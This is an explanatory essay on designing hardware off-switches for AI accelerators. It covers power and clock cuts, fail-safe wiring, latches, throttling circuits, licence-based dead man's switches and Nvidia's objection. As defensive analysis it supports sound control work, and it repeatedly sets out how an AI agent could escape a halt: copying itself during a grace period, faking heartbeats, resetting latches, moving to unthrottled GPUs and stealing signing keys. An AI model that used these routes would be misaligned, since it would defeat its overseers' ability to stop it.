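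The method works because this kind of motor turns only if several transistors switch in a precise, repeating order. Werner and colleagues rule out interference or broken components producing such a pattern by chance. At worst, they expect two simultaneous faults to make the shaft jerk by up to half a turn. Some inverters also split their six transistors into two groups of three, each with its own blocking circuit. The motor needs both groups, so either circuit alone can stop it.

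An AI chip's halt should therefore cut off something the chip needs to compute, at a point after the last programmable part. The table compares six places to do this. The speeds are rough orders of magnitude for typical hardware.

| Where to cut | Speed | What keeps running or stays stored | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply power to the server | Milliseconds to tens of milliseconds, while contacts open and capacitors drain | Disks keep their data. Other servers keep running. | Everything in the server stops, and unsaved work is lost. |
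| The accelerator's voltage regulator | Microseconds to milliseconds | The host, network card and disks keep running. The accelerator's memory may keep its data if it has a separate regulator. | The chip's current work, and any job that depends on it. |
| Clock | Nanoseconds | The chip holds its place in the computation and can carry on if the clock returns. | Little if the pause is short. Other parts may report errors. |
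| Reset | Nanoseconds to microseconds | Power stays on, and some memory may survive. The chip starts afresh when the reset signal ends. | The chip's current work. |
| Chip-to-chip links | Microseconds | Each chip keeps computing with the data it holds. | Jobs spread over several chips fail. Smaller ones continue. |
| Memory access | Under a microsecond to block, but the chip runs on until it has used up the data in its caches | Data in memory survives as long as something keeps refreshing it. | Programs on the chip hang. |

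If a person presses the button, the difference between halting in a nanosecond and halting in twenty milliseconds is trivial compared with the time the person took to decide. Speed matters more when an automatic detector triggers the halt, because a modern accelerator can do trillions of operations in twenty milliseconds.

For most purposes, power is the best thing to cut. A chip can't compute without it, and a technician can confirm with a voltmeter that it is off. The designer has to find every feed, since many accelerator cards draw power from both their slot and a separate cable. Stopping the clock is quicker but only suspends the computation. A reset halts the chip only while the circuit holds the signal, so a brief pulse restarts it. Cutting the links doesn't stop a model that fits on one chip. Of these methods, only cutting the power supply also stops the host, where programs that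 an AI agent started earlier could keep running.

A designer can also combine two cuts, as the inverters with two blocking circuits do. For example, the button could stop the clock and open the supply relay through separate wires. Stopping the clock would halt the chip quickly, and opening the relay would keep it halted.

People can also misunderstand what "off" means. Schneider Electric's *Requirements for Using the Safety-Related Function STO* warns electricians that Safe Torque Off removes power only from the motor, and that the mains and the drive's internal supply stay live. Someone who treats the function as a disconnect switch could be electrocuted. An accelerator with a stopped clock has a milder version of this problem, because a model may still be in its memory. If the owner's claim covers the contents of the memory as well as the computation, the power must also be cut.

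### How suddenly to stop

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled stop under power, then removes the power. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but leaves the power on. According to Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, the company's robot arms can use all three, depending on the circumstances.

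An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1 and must override every other function in every operating mode, according to an extract from the standard in a JVL motor manual. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, limits category 2 to changes of operating mode and rules it out when there is danger. Pausing an AI agent in software while its accelerators stay powered is a category 2 stop at best. It may be fine for routine maintenance, but a factory could not use it as an emergency stop.

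The red button that opens a relay is category 0. Many operators would prefer category 1, because a few seconds of warning would let the software save its work or hand a physical process to a simpler controller. But something could go wrong during those seconds. Werner and colleagues describe a version of category 1 in which the drive starts braking the motor and a timer cuts the power after a set time. Nothing checks the braking in the meantime, so a faulty drive could let the motor run on or even speed it up. For a sugar centrifuge, whose drum weighs tonnes and could break loose, they insist on a version that monitors the motor as it slows and cuts the power as soon as something goes wrong.

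An AI agent could misuse a grace period, for example by copying itself to another machine. If the designer allows one at all, the timer should be a hardware circuit with no input that can extend it. Disconnecting the server from the network when the timer starts would also help, because the software could then save its work to a local disk but couldn't send anything out. A circuit could also measure the accelerators' current during the grace period and cut the power early if the current doesn't drop.

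The more a stop has to monitor, though, the harder it is to build without software. Of the safety functions that Werner and colleagues describe, only Safe Torque Off and some timed stops don't require complex calculations of speed or position. Manufacturers implement the rest with microprocessors, generally two that check each other.

### What happens when a wire breaks

Suppose the wire between the red button and the relay comes loose. If the relay opens when it receives a signal, the button no longer works, and nobody may notice until an emergency. If the relay instead needs a continuous signal to stay closed, the loose wire stops the server. Someone then has to find the fault before the server can run again.

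The second arrangement is the basis of most fail-safe design. In a relay, current through a coil holds the contacts together against a spring. If the current stops for any reason, the spring pulls them apart. On a circuit board, a resistor can serve the same purpose by pulling an "enable" input to its off state unless something actively holds it on. Safe Torque Off usually works this way too. SEW-Eurodrive's *Safety concept* describes a drive whose input receives a 24-volt signal through a safety relay. Pressing the emergency stop button makes the relay disconnect that signal.

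The US Department of Energy's training guide *Radiological Safety Training for Radiation-Producing (X-Ray) Devices* (1997) calls an interlock fail-safe if "any failure that can reasonably be anticipated" leaves people safe from excessive radiation. That definition doesn't cover every possible failure. A broken wire stops the server, but a damaged wire touching a live 24-volt supply would keep the relay closed whatever anyone did to the button. Relay contacts stuck together would also keep the server running.

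One remedy for the damaged wire is a signal that keeps changing. The *Alert Handler Technical Specification* for OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design, describes emergency signals that travel on pairs of wires. The two wires in a pair carry opposite values, along with a regular heartbeat. If the values stop being opposite or the heartbeat fails, the receiving circuit triggers the emergency response. A wire stuck at one voltage cannot produce a heartbeat. A dead man's switch on a chip applies the same idea to permission to run.

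If a program on the host sends the heartbeat, the signal stops when the program crashes, which is useful. But an agent that has taken over the host can keep sending it indefinitely. A halt that has to withstand hostile software should use a heartbeat from a circuit that software cannot control.

US rules for X-ray cabinets, such as those used to inspect baggage, go further and remove nearly everything that could fail. The Code of Federal Regulations' *21 CFR 1020.40 Cabinet X Ray* (2026) requires at least two interlocks on every door. With one of them, opening the door must physically disconnect the supply to the high-voltage generator, and the disconnection may not depend on any moving part except the door itself. The other must work in a different way, and no single broken component may disable both.

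The equivalent for a server is a removable link that carries the accelerators' supply current. Once a technician has pulled the link out and taken it away, the halt doesn't depend on any spring, relay or signal that could fail. The technician has to be at the rack to remove it, so the link is a good second safeguard but a poor first one.

The drawback of fail-safe wiring is that any loose connector or blown fuse stops the server. A large training run may spread over thousands of chips, and losing one server can send the whole run back to its last saved state. After enough false stops, somebody will be tempted to bypass the halt by bridging the contacts with wire, so good connectors are worth paying for. The wiring also makes sabotage easy, since anyone who can cut a wire can stop the server. For an emergency halt, stopping unnecessarily is usually better than failing to stop, provided that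 shutting the server down isn't itself dangerous.

### Staying stopped

If the red button springs back when the person lets go, the relay could close again and restart the server. A latch prevents this by keeping the server stopped until someone resets it.

Electricians have long built latches from a single relay with a start button and a stop button. Pressing start sends current through the relay's coil, which pulls the contacts closed. One of those contacts gives the current a second path to the coil, around the start button, so the relay stays closed after the person lets go. Pressing stop cuts off the coil's current, and the contacts spring open, which also breaks the second path. Releasing stop doesn't restore the current, so the relay stays open until someone presses start again.

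This latch also stays open after a power cut, which is easy to overlook in an electronic version. An electronic latch is a one-bit memory that may come back from a power cut in either state unless the designer makes it always start in the stopped state. Without that safeguard, an agent that controlled the server's management controller could clear the latch by switching the power off and on.

The X-ray rules also require a deliberate restart. After an interlock interrupts the X-rays, someone has to operate a control to bring them back, and closing the door is not enough. A neighbouring section of the Code of Federal Regulations, 21 CFR 1020.31, covers equipment for taking X-ray images. When an automatic exposure ends because it reached a safety limit, the machine has to show a visible signal, and an operator has to reset it by hand before the next automatic exposure. The signal is worth copying,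 because an operator who doesn't know why a server stopped may turn it back on.

The designer also needs to check which part of the chain holds the latch. Some motor drives restart as soon as the signal returns to the Safe Torque Off input, so another part must hold the latch. SEW-Eurodrive gives the example of an emergency stop button that stays down once pressed. A reset button should take effect when the person releases it, so that nobody can defeat the latch by taping the button down.

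An operator with ten thousand servers will want to reset them remotely, but a remote reset is a software input, and an attacker who gains access to it can end the halt. A reasonable compromise is two latches in series. Automatic detectors trip one, which administrators can reset over the network. The red button trips the other, which only a key at the rack can reset. The owner can then claim that a stop from the button lasts until someone turns the key, but can't claim this for an automatic stop.

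### The MacBook camera light

Even a halt with a sound actuator and a good latch fails if software can change a setting that disables it. The best-known example comes from a laptop camera.

In 2008, the Lower Merion School District in Pennsylvania gave its students MacBooks with remote administration software. Over the next 18 months, officials captured more than 30,000 images through the webcams. The first clue was a green light next to the camera that came on briefly with every picture. People who spied on strangers through webcams hated these lights, and told each other on forums that nobody could turn them off because they were part of the hardware. In *iSeeYou*, Brocker and Checkoway (2014) showed that on the model of MacBook those students had, an ordinary application could turn the light off without an administrator's password.

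The camera contained an image sensor and a microcontroller, a small processor that passed the pictures to the computer. A single wire from the microcontroller controlled both the sensor's standby input and the light. In one state of the wire, the sensor was on standby and the light was off, and in the other, the sensor was working and the light was on. This looks like a proper interlock, because no firmware can put one wire in two states at once.

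However, the sensor also had a configuration register, a small piece of memory that holds settings, and one setting could make the sensor ignore the standby input. Brocker and Checkoway changed that setting by loading new firmware into the microcontroller. After that, the wire controlled only the light, and the camera could record with the light off. Their result applied to the first generation of built-in cameras, which Apple used until roughly 2008, and they made no claim about later ones.

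The light had correctly shown the signal on the wire, but the sensor no longer depended on that signal. Brocker and Checkoway suggest connecting the light to something the sensor needs, such as its power supply. The microcontroller could still turn the camera on at any time, but doing so would also turn on the light. The sensor's reset input would work too, because a sensor in reset cannot take pictures. They are more cautious about using the sensor's output signals, since settings can often change what those signals mean, and this would repeat the original mistake.

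Apple's later microphone disconnect uses the safer kind of wiring, because no setting inside the microphone can send data down a disabled line or replace a missing clock. The lid sensor also triggers the disconnect, whereas a program controlled the wire to the camera. Apple's description allows for "a similar effective control" in place of the clock, so a reviewer would want to know what that control is on each model and whether any setting could make the microphone ignore it.

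A server board's designer could easily repeat the camera's mistake. Many voltage regulators have an enable input but also accept commands over a small digital bus, and on some, a command can make the regulator ignore the enable input. A stop button connected to that input would pass every test until someone sent that command. A relay that cuts the regulator's own supply is much safer, because no setting lets a regulator run without power.

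### Ports left over from the factory

The camera's second weakness was that the function for loading new firmware was built into the microcontroller's hardware, so the firmware already running could not block a replacement. Brocker and Checkoway wrote an extension for the Mac's operating system that blocked attempts to load new firmware, but an attacker with root access could bypass it. They concluded that the microcontroller was unsuitable for any system where security matters. They also reprogrammed the camera to act as a keyboard and type commands into the computer, which let malicious code escape from a virtual machine, a simulated computer meant to contain it. A programmable part in a halt path can therefore create dangers unrelated to halting.

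Most complex chips still contain test circuits from manufacturing, which let the factory set and read nearly every stored bit to find defects. Debug ports let engineers pause a processor and change its memory. On some servers, the management controller is connected to these ports so that technicians can diagnose faults remotely. An agent that took over the management controller might be able to change halt logic that has no ordinary software input.

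The simplest solution is to build the halt from parts that have no test ports, such as relays, resistors and basic logic gates. If the halt logic has to share a chip with other circuits, the manufacturer can permanently disable the test port by blowing a fuse after the factory tests, much as Apple locks the calibration of its lid sensors. The designer can also make test mode force the halt's output to "stop", so that technicians could still test the logic years later but nobody could use test mode to keep the accelerators running. Proving that no other input remains is a separate job that has to be done before manufacture.

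Some designs let software configure a circuit and then lock the settings. OpenTitan's alert handler collects warnings from around the chip, such as an abnormal voltage, and first gives the processor a chance to deal with them. If the processor fails to respond, perhaps because an attacker controls it, the alert handler can escalate in hardware, for example by resetting the chip or wiping its secrets. Software sets which warnings count and how long the handler waits, but once it locks these settings, it cannot change them until the next reset.

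Locking is optional, though. OpenTitan's *Programmer's Guide* lists it as a step software can take when setting up the alert handler. The protection therefore depends on the start-up software choosing sensible settings and locking them every time the chip starts. This may be enough if the chip checks its start-up software thoroughly, but anyone making a claim about the halt would have to list that software as an assumption, which a fixed wire would not require.

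### Slowing the chip instead of stopping it

A relay stops everything on a chip, including work unrelated to the emergency. In their July 2026 study of throttling, Ma and Forzani looked for a less drastic limit that a circuit could impose inside the chip. They simulated an A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, running the matrix calculations that take up most of a language model's time. They tried ten ways of slowing the movement of data around the chip and selected four.

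A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data the chip fetches. It then generates the answer piece by piece, and the chip spends much of that time waiting for data. Three of the four cuts act on the L2 cache, fast memory that the whole chip shares. The fourth acts on "shared memory", which despite its name is a smaller store inside each core.

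The table shows how much speed is lost when each resource is cut to one eighth of its normal level, or when the cache's delay is made eight times as long. It also shows how many flip-flops (circuits that store one bit each) each change would add to the chip. The last column gives the time the chip took to settle at its new speed while processing a prompt.

| What the circuit restricts | Loss while processing the prompt | Loss while generating the answer | Added flip-flops | Time to settle |
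|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 cache size | 80% | 3% | 5,120 | About 80,000 cycles (57 microseconds) |
| L2 cache delay | 3% | 80% | 10,680 | No comparable figure, because this cut acts on the other phase |
| L2 cache bandwidth | 66% | 19% | 10,400 | 5,000–7,000 cycles (4–5 microseconds) |
| Access to shared memory | 63% | 17% | None | About 5,000 cycles (4 microseconds) |

An 80% loss of speed makes a job take five times as long. None of the four cuts has this effect in both phases. For example, a circuit that only shrank the cache would barely slow a model already generating its answer. A useful throttle would have to combine at least two of the cuts.

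Each cut takes effect within a single clock cycle, but the chip needs longer to settle. Shrinking the cache takes longest because old data stays usable until new data replaces it. At the A100's 1.41 GHz, the 80,000 cycles last about 57 microseconds, not the roughly 50 milliseconds that Ma and Forzani give. Either way, the throttle would act long before a person could react.

The cuts also need little extra circuitry and are fairly selective. Ten thousand flip-flops need a few hundred thousand transistors, and an A100 has about 54 billion. Ma and Forzani tested six programs unrelated to language models, including scientific and graphics software. The cache restrictions slowed these programs far less than they slowed the language model. The limit on shared memory did too, with one exception. Switching off some of the chip's cores slowed nearly everything.

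These results are good evidence that such a circuit would slow a language model if someone activated it, but they do not show whether an adversary could deactivate it. Ma and Forzani call their mechanism "non-bypassable", but they assume this rather than demonstrate it. In their threat model, the adversary has broad access to the host's software and possibly physical access to the chip. They assume that nobody can alter the circuits on the chip and that the throttle has no interface visible to software, and a simulation of memory traffic cannot test either assumption.

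A manufacturer would have to make both assumptions true. Each throttle has a selector that determines how deep the cut goes. Ma and Forzani suggest setting it with a cryptographically signed command from a trusted authority, or with a circuit on the chip that recognises dangerous behaviour. They acknowledge that the second option depends on advances in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. They also chose mechanisms that chip designers already use, which keeps the cost down. But their way of shrinking the cache resembles a feature of Intel processors that system software normally controls. If a designer copied that feature along with its control registers, the throttle would have the same flaw as the MacBook camera.

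Ma and Forzani argue that a model could not regain much speed by rewriting its own code, because the programs they tested already adapt well to the available hardware. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by optimising a model for the throttled chip. An agent with access to a second, unthrottled GPU could move its work there.

### What a circuit can and cannot judge

A circuit with a few components can test whether a current is above a limit, a counter has reached a certain number or a timer has run out. With much more logic, it can also check a digital signature. None of these tests reveals what an AI agent is trying to do. An accelerator may draw the same current when the agent is translating a manual as when it is breaking into another company's servers.

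A simple current limit could still catch an agent that starts an unauthorised training run on chips that should be idle, because idle accelerators draw much less power than busy ones. The limit would miss an agent that does something harmful as part of its ordinary workload. Lowering it wouldn't help much, because that would interrupt legitimate work as well.

*Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) proposes splitting the work between software and hardware in systems such as drone swarms. Software interprets the situation and attaches a short label to each message, with fields such as the sender, time, expiry date and confidence level. Hardware then checks the labels and releases an action only if the messages are current, the required conditions are met and any necessary human approval is present. The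 design is only a concept so far. The hardware can reject every expired message, but it cannot detect when the software wrongly reports 95% confidence.

Borghoff and colleagues would build this layer with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the owner can change by loading a new configuration. They value this flexibility because a swarm's tasks change during a mission. In a halt path, though, software might be able to rewrite the configuration, just as it might rewrite the policies in Nvidia's Sentry.

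The circuit can't recognise most emergencies, so a person or a program has to. A designer can use sophisticated detection software without relying on it completely by wiring each detector so that it can trip the latch but cannot reset it or block a signal from another detector or the red button. An agent that takes over a detector can cause false alarms or suppress that detector's alarms, but it cannot stop a person from halting the server.

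A detector that fails to trigger is still a serious problem when nobody is near the button. The designer could add a dead man's switch that halts the chip unless signed approvals keep arriving. The circuit can check that each approval was signed with the right key, but not whether the approval should have been given.

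## Chips that stop unless they are authorised to run

If someone steals the server with the red button and sets it up in a warehouse in another country, the button still works, but the only people who can reach it don't want the server to stop. A regulator has the same problem when a data centre's owner ignores its orders.

A thief can block a stop command by unplugging the network cable or putting the server in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Blocking messages doesn't defeat a dead man's switch, because the chips stop when permission no longer arrives. However, honest owners also need regular permission, and their chips may stop because of a network fault or a slow official.

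### What a stop command can do

A stop command can still be useful for chips it can reach, because it can be fast and hard to forge. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis (Forzani, 2026), describes a circuit inside a GPU that watches the data going to memory. When the circuit recognises a 64-byte message from a trusted monitor outside the GPU, it disables or slows the chip. Each message includes a code that only someone with a secret key can produce, and a counter prevents an attacker from recording a message and reusing it.

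Checking a message takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly a microsecond at the A100's clock speed. The circuit would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area. Forzani tested the design in the code that describes the circuits of two GPUs, not in a manufactured chip.

The operating system cannot detect this circuit, but the message still has to reach the GPU's memory, and hostile software might recognise and discard it. Forzani therefore tried hiding the message in ordinary sentences. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, and these sentences produced numbers that encoded the message. However, a statistical test could identify the sentences as unusual, and the program that decoded them had a different pattern of activity from a model doing normal work. Even a perfectly hidden message wouldn't help against a thief who keeps all outside messages from reaching the GPU.

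The circuit also stores the secret key that the monitor uses to create messages. Anyone who extracted the key from one chip could forge messages to it and to any other chip with the same key.

### How a security block works

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, September 2025) proposes a dead man's switch whose main version stores no secret on the chip. The paper contains a design and some estimates but no test results, and no manufacturer is known to have built a chip with this switch.

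The chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block performs some simple function that the chip can't do without, such as sending data left or right depending on the first bit of its address. Every block goes through the same steps independently:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so its function doesn't work.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once.
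3. The chip's owner sends the nonce to an authoriser, such as a national regulator or an international body.
4. If the authoriser approves, it signs the nonce with a secret key. The result is a licence.
5. The block checks that the signature is genuine and matches its nonce. If so, it raises its allowance by a set amount.
6. Each operation the block performs reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops working until it receives another licence.

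The nonce prevents the owner from saving a genuine licence and using it again. An old licence contains an old nonce, and the block accepts only a licence with the newest one.

The authoriser signs licences with a private key, and each block checks the signatures with the matching public key. The public key can't create signatures, so an attacker who reads it out of the chip can't use it to make licences. The manufacturer would hardwire the public key so that nobody could replace it.

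Ordinary software can carry the nonces out of the chip and the licences back in. An AI agent that took over this software couldn't create a licence. It could drop or alter messages, but that would only make the chip stop sooner.

Petrie argues that with thousands of blocks instead of one, an attacker has to disable most of them without damaging the functions they control. This assumes that no single disturbance can defeat many blocks at once. The design is meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, mainly by a secret project with about a billion dollars to spend, so it would still meet its aim if a laboratory unlocked one chip after months of work. Petrie treats defending against a nation-state with physical access to the chips as a more ambitious goal.

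### What a licence limits

A licence allows a certain amount of work. At the A100's 1.41 billion cycles per second, a block that performs one operation per cycle needs an allowance of about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations to run for a day. If the authoriser refuses to renew the licence, the chip keeps running until the allowance is used up.

This makes the design a poor emergency stop, so a data centre with these chips would still need a red button. If licences last a day, an AI agent that starts causing harm in the morning may be able to continue for the rest of the day. Shorter licences would help, but the authoriser would have to issue more of them. Even with daily licences, a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need ten billion licences a day, or about 116,000 signatures per second. Renewing them every minute, the interval Nitzberg suggested, would take about 167 million signatures per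 second, unless one signature could cover many blocks.

A chip that isn't doing much also uses up its allowance slowly. An owner who expects to be refused further authorisation could leave the chip powered but idle and save the remaining allowance for later. The designer should therefore claim that the chip can perform only a certain number of further operations, not that it will stop by a certain time.

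The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so the owner can't save it by switching the chip off. If a thief unplugs a server and takes it away, its chips won't work when it is plugged back in.

The thief could still try to get new licences through an accomplice. A random nonce doesn't identify the chip that generated it, so the owner of a hundred approved chips could submit nonces from a hundred stolen ones instead. The approved chips would then stop for lack of licences. The authoriser can limit the total amount of computing by counting the licences it issues, but it can't be sure which chips are doing it. To halt a particular data centre, it would need some way to link each nonce to a chip.

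### Checking the arithmetic

The blocks would take up little of the chip. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* rounds up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100.

The larger burden is design work. Engineers would have to fit thousands of extra circuits into a tightly packed layout without slowing the chip down, and a mistake in those circuits could stop legitimate customers from using the chip. New hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and existing chips would stay in use for years after that.

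The paper also estimates the chance that a new nonce matches one that already has a licence, which would let an attacker reuse the old licence. It assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences per block per day for five years. That comes to 3.65 × 10¹² licences, but the paper gives 36 × 10¹². A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the chance is about 10⁻²⁶, not the paper's 10⁻²⁵. The paper's total would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip, the number it uses to calculate the area.

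The mistake makes no practical difference, because even the chance that any two of those 3.65 trillion nonces match is only about 2 in 100 trillion. A faulty random number generator is a much more realistic problem. If an attacker could force the generator to produce only a few different numbers, an old licence would soon work again. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness, so that biasing one of them isn't enough.

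The number of blocks matters more for the amount of data that leaves the chip. Petrie puts this at about 10 kilobytes, which is roughly right for 1,000 blocks with a 16-byte nonce each, but 10,000 blocks would produce 160 kilobytes. Some data centres keep their computers off outside networks to protect secrets, and their owners may not want to export even that much. Nonces are supposed to look random, so the owners would struggle to tell whether a malicious block had hidden stolen data in one.

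### Blocks that rely on something else

If every block used the same method, one discovery could unlock them all. For example, a powerful enough quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public one and then produce unlimited licences. Petrie therefore proposes putting several kinds of block on each chip.

One kind of block doesn't need a random number generator. Its nonce combines the block's identification number with a count of the licences it has used, which it records by using up one write-once antifuse per licence. Daily licences for five years need about 1,800 antifuses, so Petrie suggests 2,000. At two licences a day, the rate in the nonce estimate, these would run out in less than three years. Every restart would also use one up, because it resets the allowance to zero and the block then needs a new licence.

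Changing an antifuse takes a high voltage from outside the block, and an attacker might be able to cut that voltage off. The count would then stay the same, and the last licence would work again. A careful designer would make the block confirm that the count has changed before it raises the allowance.

A second kind of block replaces the public key with a secret key that it shares with the authoriser. Current quantum computing methods are much less effective against this type of cryptography. But an attacker could extract the secret key from the chip, so each block needs its own. The authoriser therefore has to know which block it is dealing with, so it can refuse to authorise a particular chip. The identification number in the first kind of block also makes this possible.

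The third kind uses no cryptography. The manufacturer stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the authoriser a copy. Each nonce selects 50 of them, and the licence must contain their correct values. If the authoriser issues 100 licences over five years, it reveals at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret. Petrie reasons that someone who has recorded every licence would know about 25 of the next 50 bits and would have to guess the other 25. That could take 2²⁵ (about 34 million) attempts, or about a year with a one-second delay for each.

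That estimate is too optimistic if the attacker can request a new nonce after each failure, for example by restarting the chip, because some nonces will select many more bits that the attacker already knows. On average, the attacker knows half of the bits and guesses half of the others correctly, so the chance of getting any one bit right is 75%. The chance of getting all 50 right is about 1 in 1.8 million, so at one attempt per second the attack would take about three weeks on average. A simple fix is to double both the size of the secret and the number of bits in each licence, which would increase the average to about 100,000 years.

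### Simpler and more flexible designs

Security blocks would require a new generation of chips, but some earlier proposals could work sooner. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed "operating licences" for data-centre AI chips. A security module would block the chip from running unless it had approved, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. CNAS noted that many chips already have some of the necessary features, and estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to protect them adequately against physical attack.

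*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that needs only a firmware update. Each licence is a small signed file that names one chip and allows it a certain number of clock cycles (10¹⁵ in the paper's example, enough for about a week). The firmware checks the signature, records the licence's number so that nobody can reuse it, and counts down the cycles. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. Based on Nvidia's public documentation, the H100 appears to have the most important security features the design needs.

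The speed comes with weaker security. The chip accepts any firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature and isn't older than a minimum version stored on the chip. If a release has a serious flaw, the manufacturer can publish a fix and ask owners to raise the minimum version, but an owner who wants to exploit the flaw can ignore the request and keep using the old release.

Owners could also stockpile these licences, because the authoriser can issue them long before the chip needs them. The chip would then keep running for weeks or months after the authoriser stopped issuing new ones. Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before giving it more. If the chip has no secure place to record used licences, it could instead send a request containing random data each time it starts, as the later security blocks do.

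*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) recommends licensing through firmware to reduce the number of working chips that smugglers obtain, but not as perfect security or a replacement for export controls. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a chip whose licence has expired may either shut down or keep running at reduced capacity.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes sealing each AI accelerator in an enclosure with a secure processor that handles everything going in or out. The design is meant to enforce many different rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. The secure processor could block the accelerator if it had gone too long without a licence, or if its own firmware was older than the version the licence required. When the paper was written, work was under way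 on a prototype made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit, though it was not meant to meet all the security requirements.

Like Nvidia's Sentry, the secure processor is a separate processor that performs checks. It has the same weakness, because whoever can approve an update can change its rules. Petrie and colleagues would require several parties to approve each update.

Governments could use compulsory updates to impose ever stricter rules. One proposed remedy is to let any chip return permanently to a basic set of rules, such as a limit on how many chips can work together. This protects owners, but the chip then no longer has a true off-switch, because refusing permission doesn't stop it.

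The designs differ most clearly in what happens when the authority sends nothing:

| Design | What enforces the halt | What happens if no message arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Forzani's stop command | One circuit with a secret key | The chip keeps running. |
| CNAS's operating licence | A security module | The chip stops when its licence expires. |
| Petrie's firmware licence | The chip's firmware | The chip stops when it has used all its stored licences. |
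| Flexible guarantees, from Petrie and colleagues | A secure processor in a sealed enclosure | The chip stops when its licence expires, or continues under the basic rules. |
| Security blocks, from *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* | Thousands of circuits across the chip | The chip stops when its allowance runs out or it loses power. |

### Who holds the keys

An attacker who steals the authoriser's private key can sign a licence for any nonce without tampering with the chip, and all 10,000 blocks will accept it. An AI agent that is good at breaking into computers might find the authoriser an easier target than the hardware.

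A hardwired public key makes this problem worse. Manufacturers can usually replace a compromised key in firmware with an update, but they can't change a key that is part of the circuit. Anyone who stole the private key could therefore authorise every chip with the matching public key for as long as those chips lasted. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that a stolen key would affect only one batch.

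If the keys used to sign licences are destroyed, every chip that depends on them soon stops for good. Keeping backups in several places protects against this, but it also gives thieves more places to steal the keys from.

Quorum signing protects against both stolen and lost keys. The authoriser gives separate keys to several organisations, and a licence needs signatures from a minimum number of them. If it needs three out of five, a thief has to steal three keys, and the chips keep working unless three keys are lost.

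The number of signatures a licence needs also determines who can halt the chips. If it needs three out of five, any three organisations can stop the chips by refusing to sign. If it needs all five, any one organisation can stop them. This might appeal to people who worry most about dangerous AI, but losing a single key would disable every chip permanently. If it needs only one, all five organisations would have to agree to a halt, and a thief could authorise the chips with one stolen key.

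Communications can also fail because of a storm, a cut cable or a deliberate attack. Petrie would let licences last for several days, to give owners time to find another route, such as a satellite link or a courier with a storage device. But longer licences make it harder to stop chips quickly, because a chip can keep running for longer after the authoriser has refused permission.

For data centres that keep their computers off outside networks, Petrie and colleagues suggest a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. Licences could then come in without any risk of secrets leaving by the same route. This suits licences that an authoriser can prepare in advance, but it isn't enough for most security blocks, which must first send out a random nonce for the authoriser to sign.

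Even with safe keys and good communications, the authoriser has to know when to refuse. A nonce contains no information about what the chip is doing, so if the authoriser's computers approve every request from a registered customer, an AI agent that has taken over the customer's data centre will keep getting licences. The authoriser needs another source of information, such as its own monitoring, inspectors or reports from the company, and someone with the power to act on it.

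### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia, whose GPUs would be the most important chips to control, opposes the idea. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), it says that its GPUs have no kill switches and shouldn't have any. It argues that building them in "would be a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who gained control of the switch could disable a lot of equipment at once. Nvidia's GPUs are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems as well as data centres.

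The company compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government eventually abandoned it.

Parts of this argument don't apply to the designs above. A published licensing scheme isn't a secret backdoor, and a security block needs no access to a customer's data. CNAS would use licences mainly on data-centre AI chips, so hospital scanners could be exempt. An AI company could also hold the keys to its own chips, in which case no outsider would control them.

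Thousands of blocks make the chip harder to attack, but they all depend on the same authority. Quorum signing prevents an attacker from forging a licence with one stolen key. However, an attacker who disrupts the licensing service for long enough can still stop every chip that depends on it. Longer licences reduce this danger but make the halt slower. A country that ran its hospitals and power grid on AI might reasonably decide that this risk is greater than the risk the switch is meant to remove.

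The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies to Nvidia by defending a US bill that would require exporters to verify where their AI chips are, in order to catch smugglers. One method measures how long a signal takes to travel to the chip and back, which gives its location to within about 50 miles. A chip in the wrong country would keep working normally. The Fund agrees with Nvidia about kill switches and states that the bill "explicitly forbids" them.

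The July 2025 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* provides that nothing in it directs the Secretary of Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (June 2026) keeps nearly the same clause. The Act itself therefore doesn't call for kill switches, but it doesn't stop a manufacturer from adding one. Another clause preserves any enforcement powers the Secretary has under other laws.

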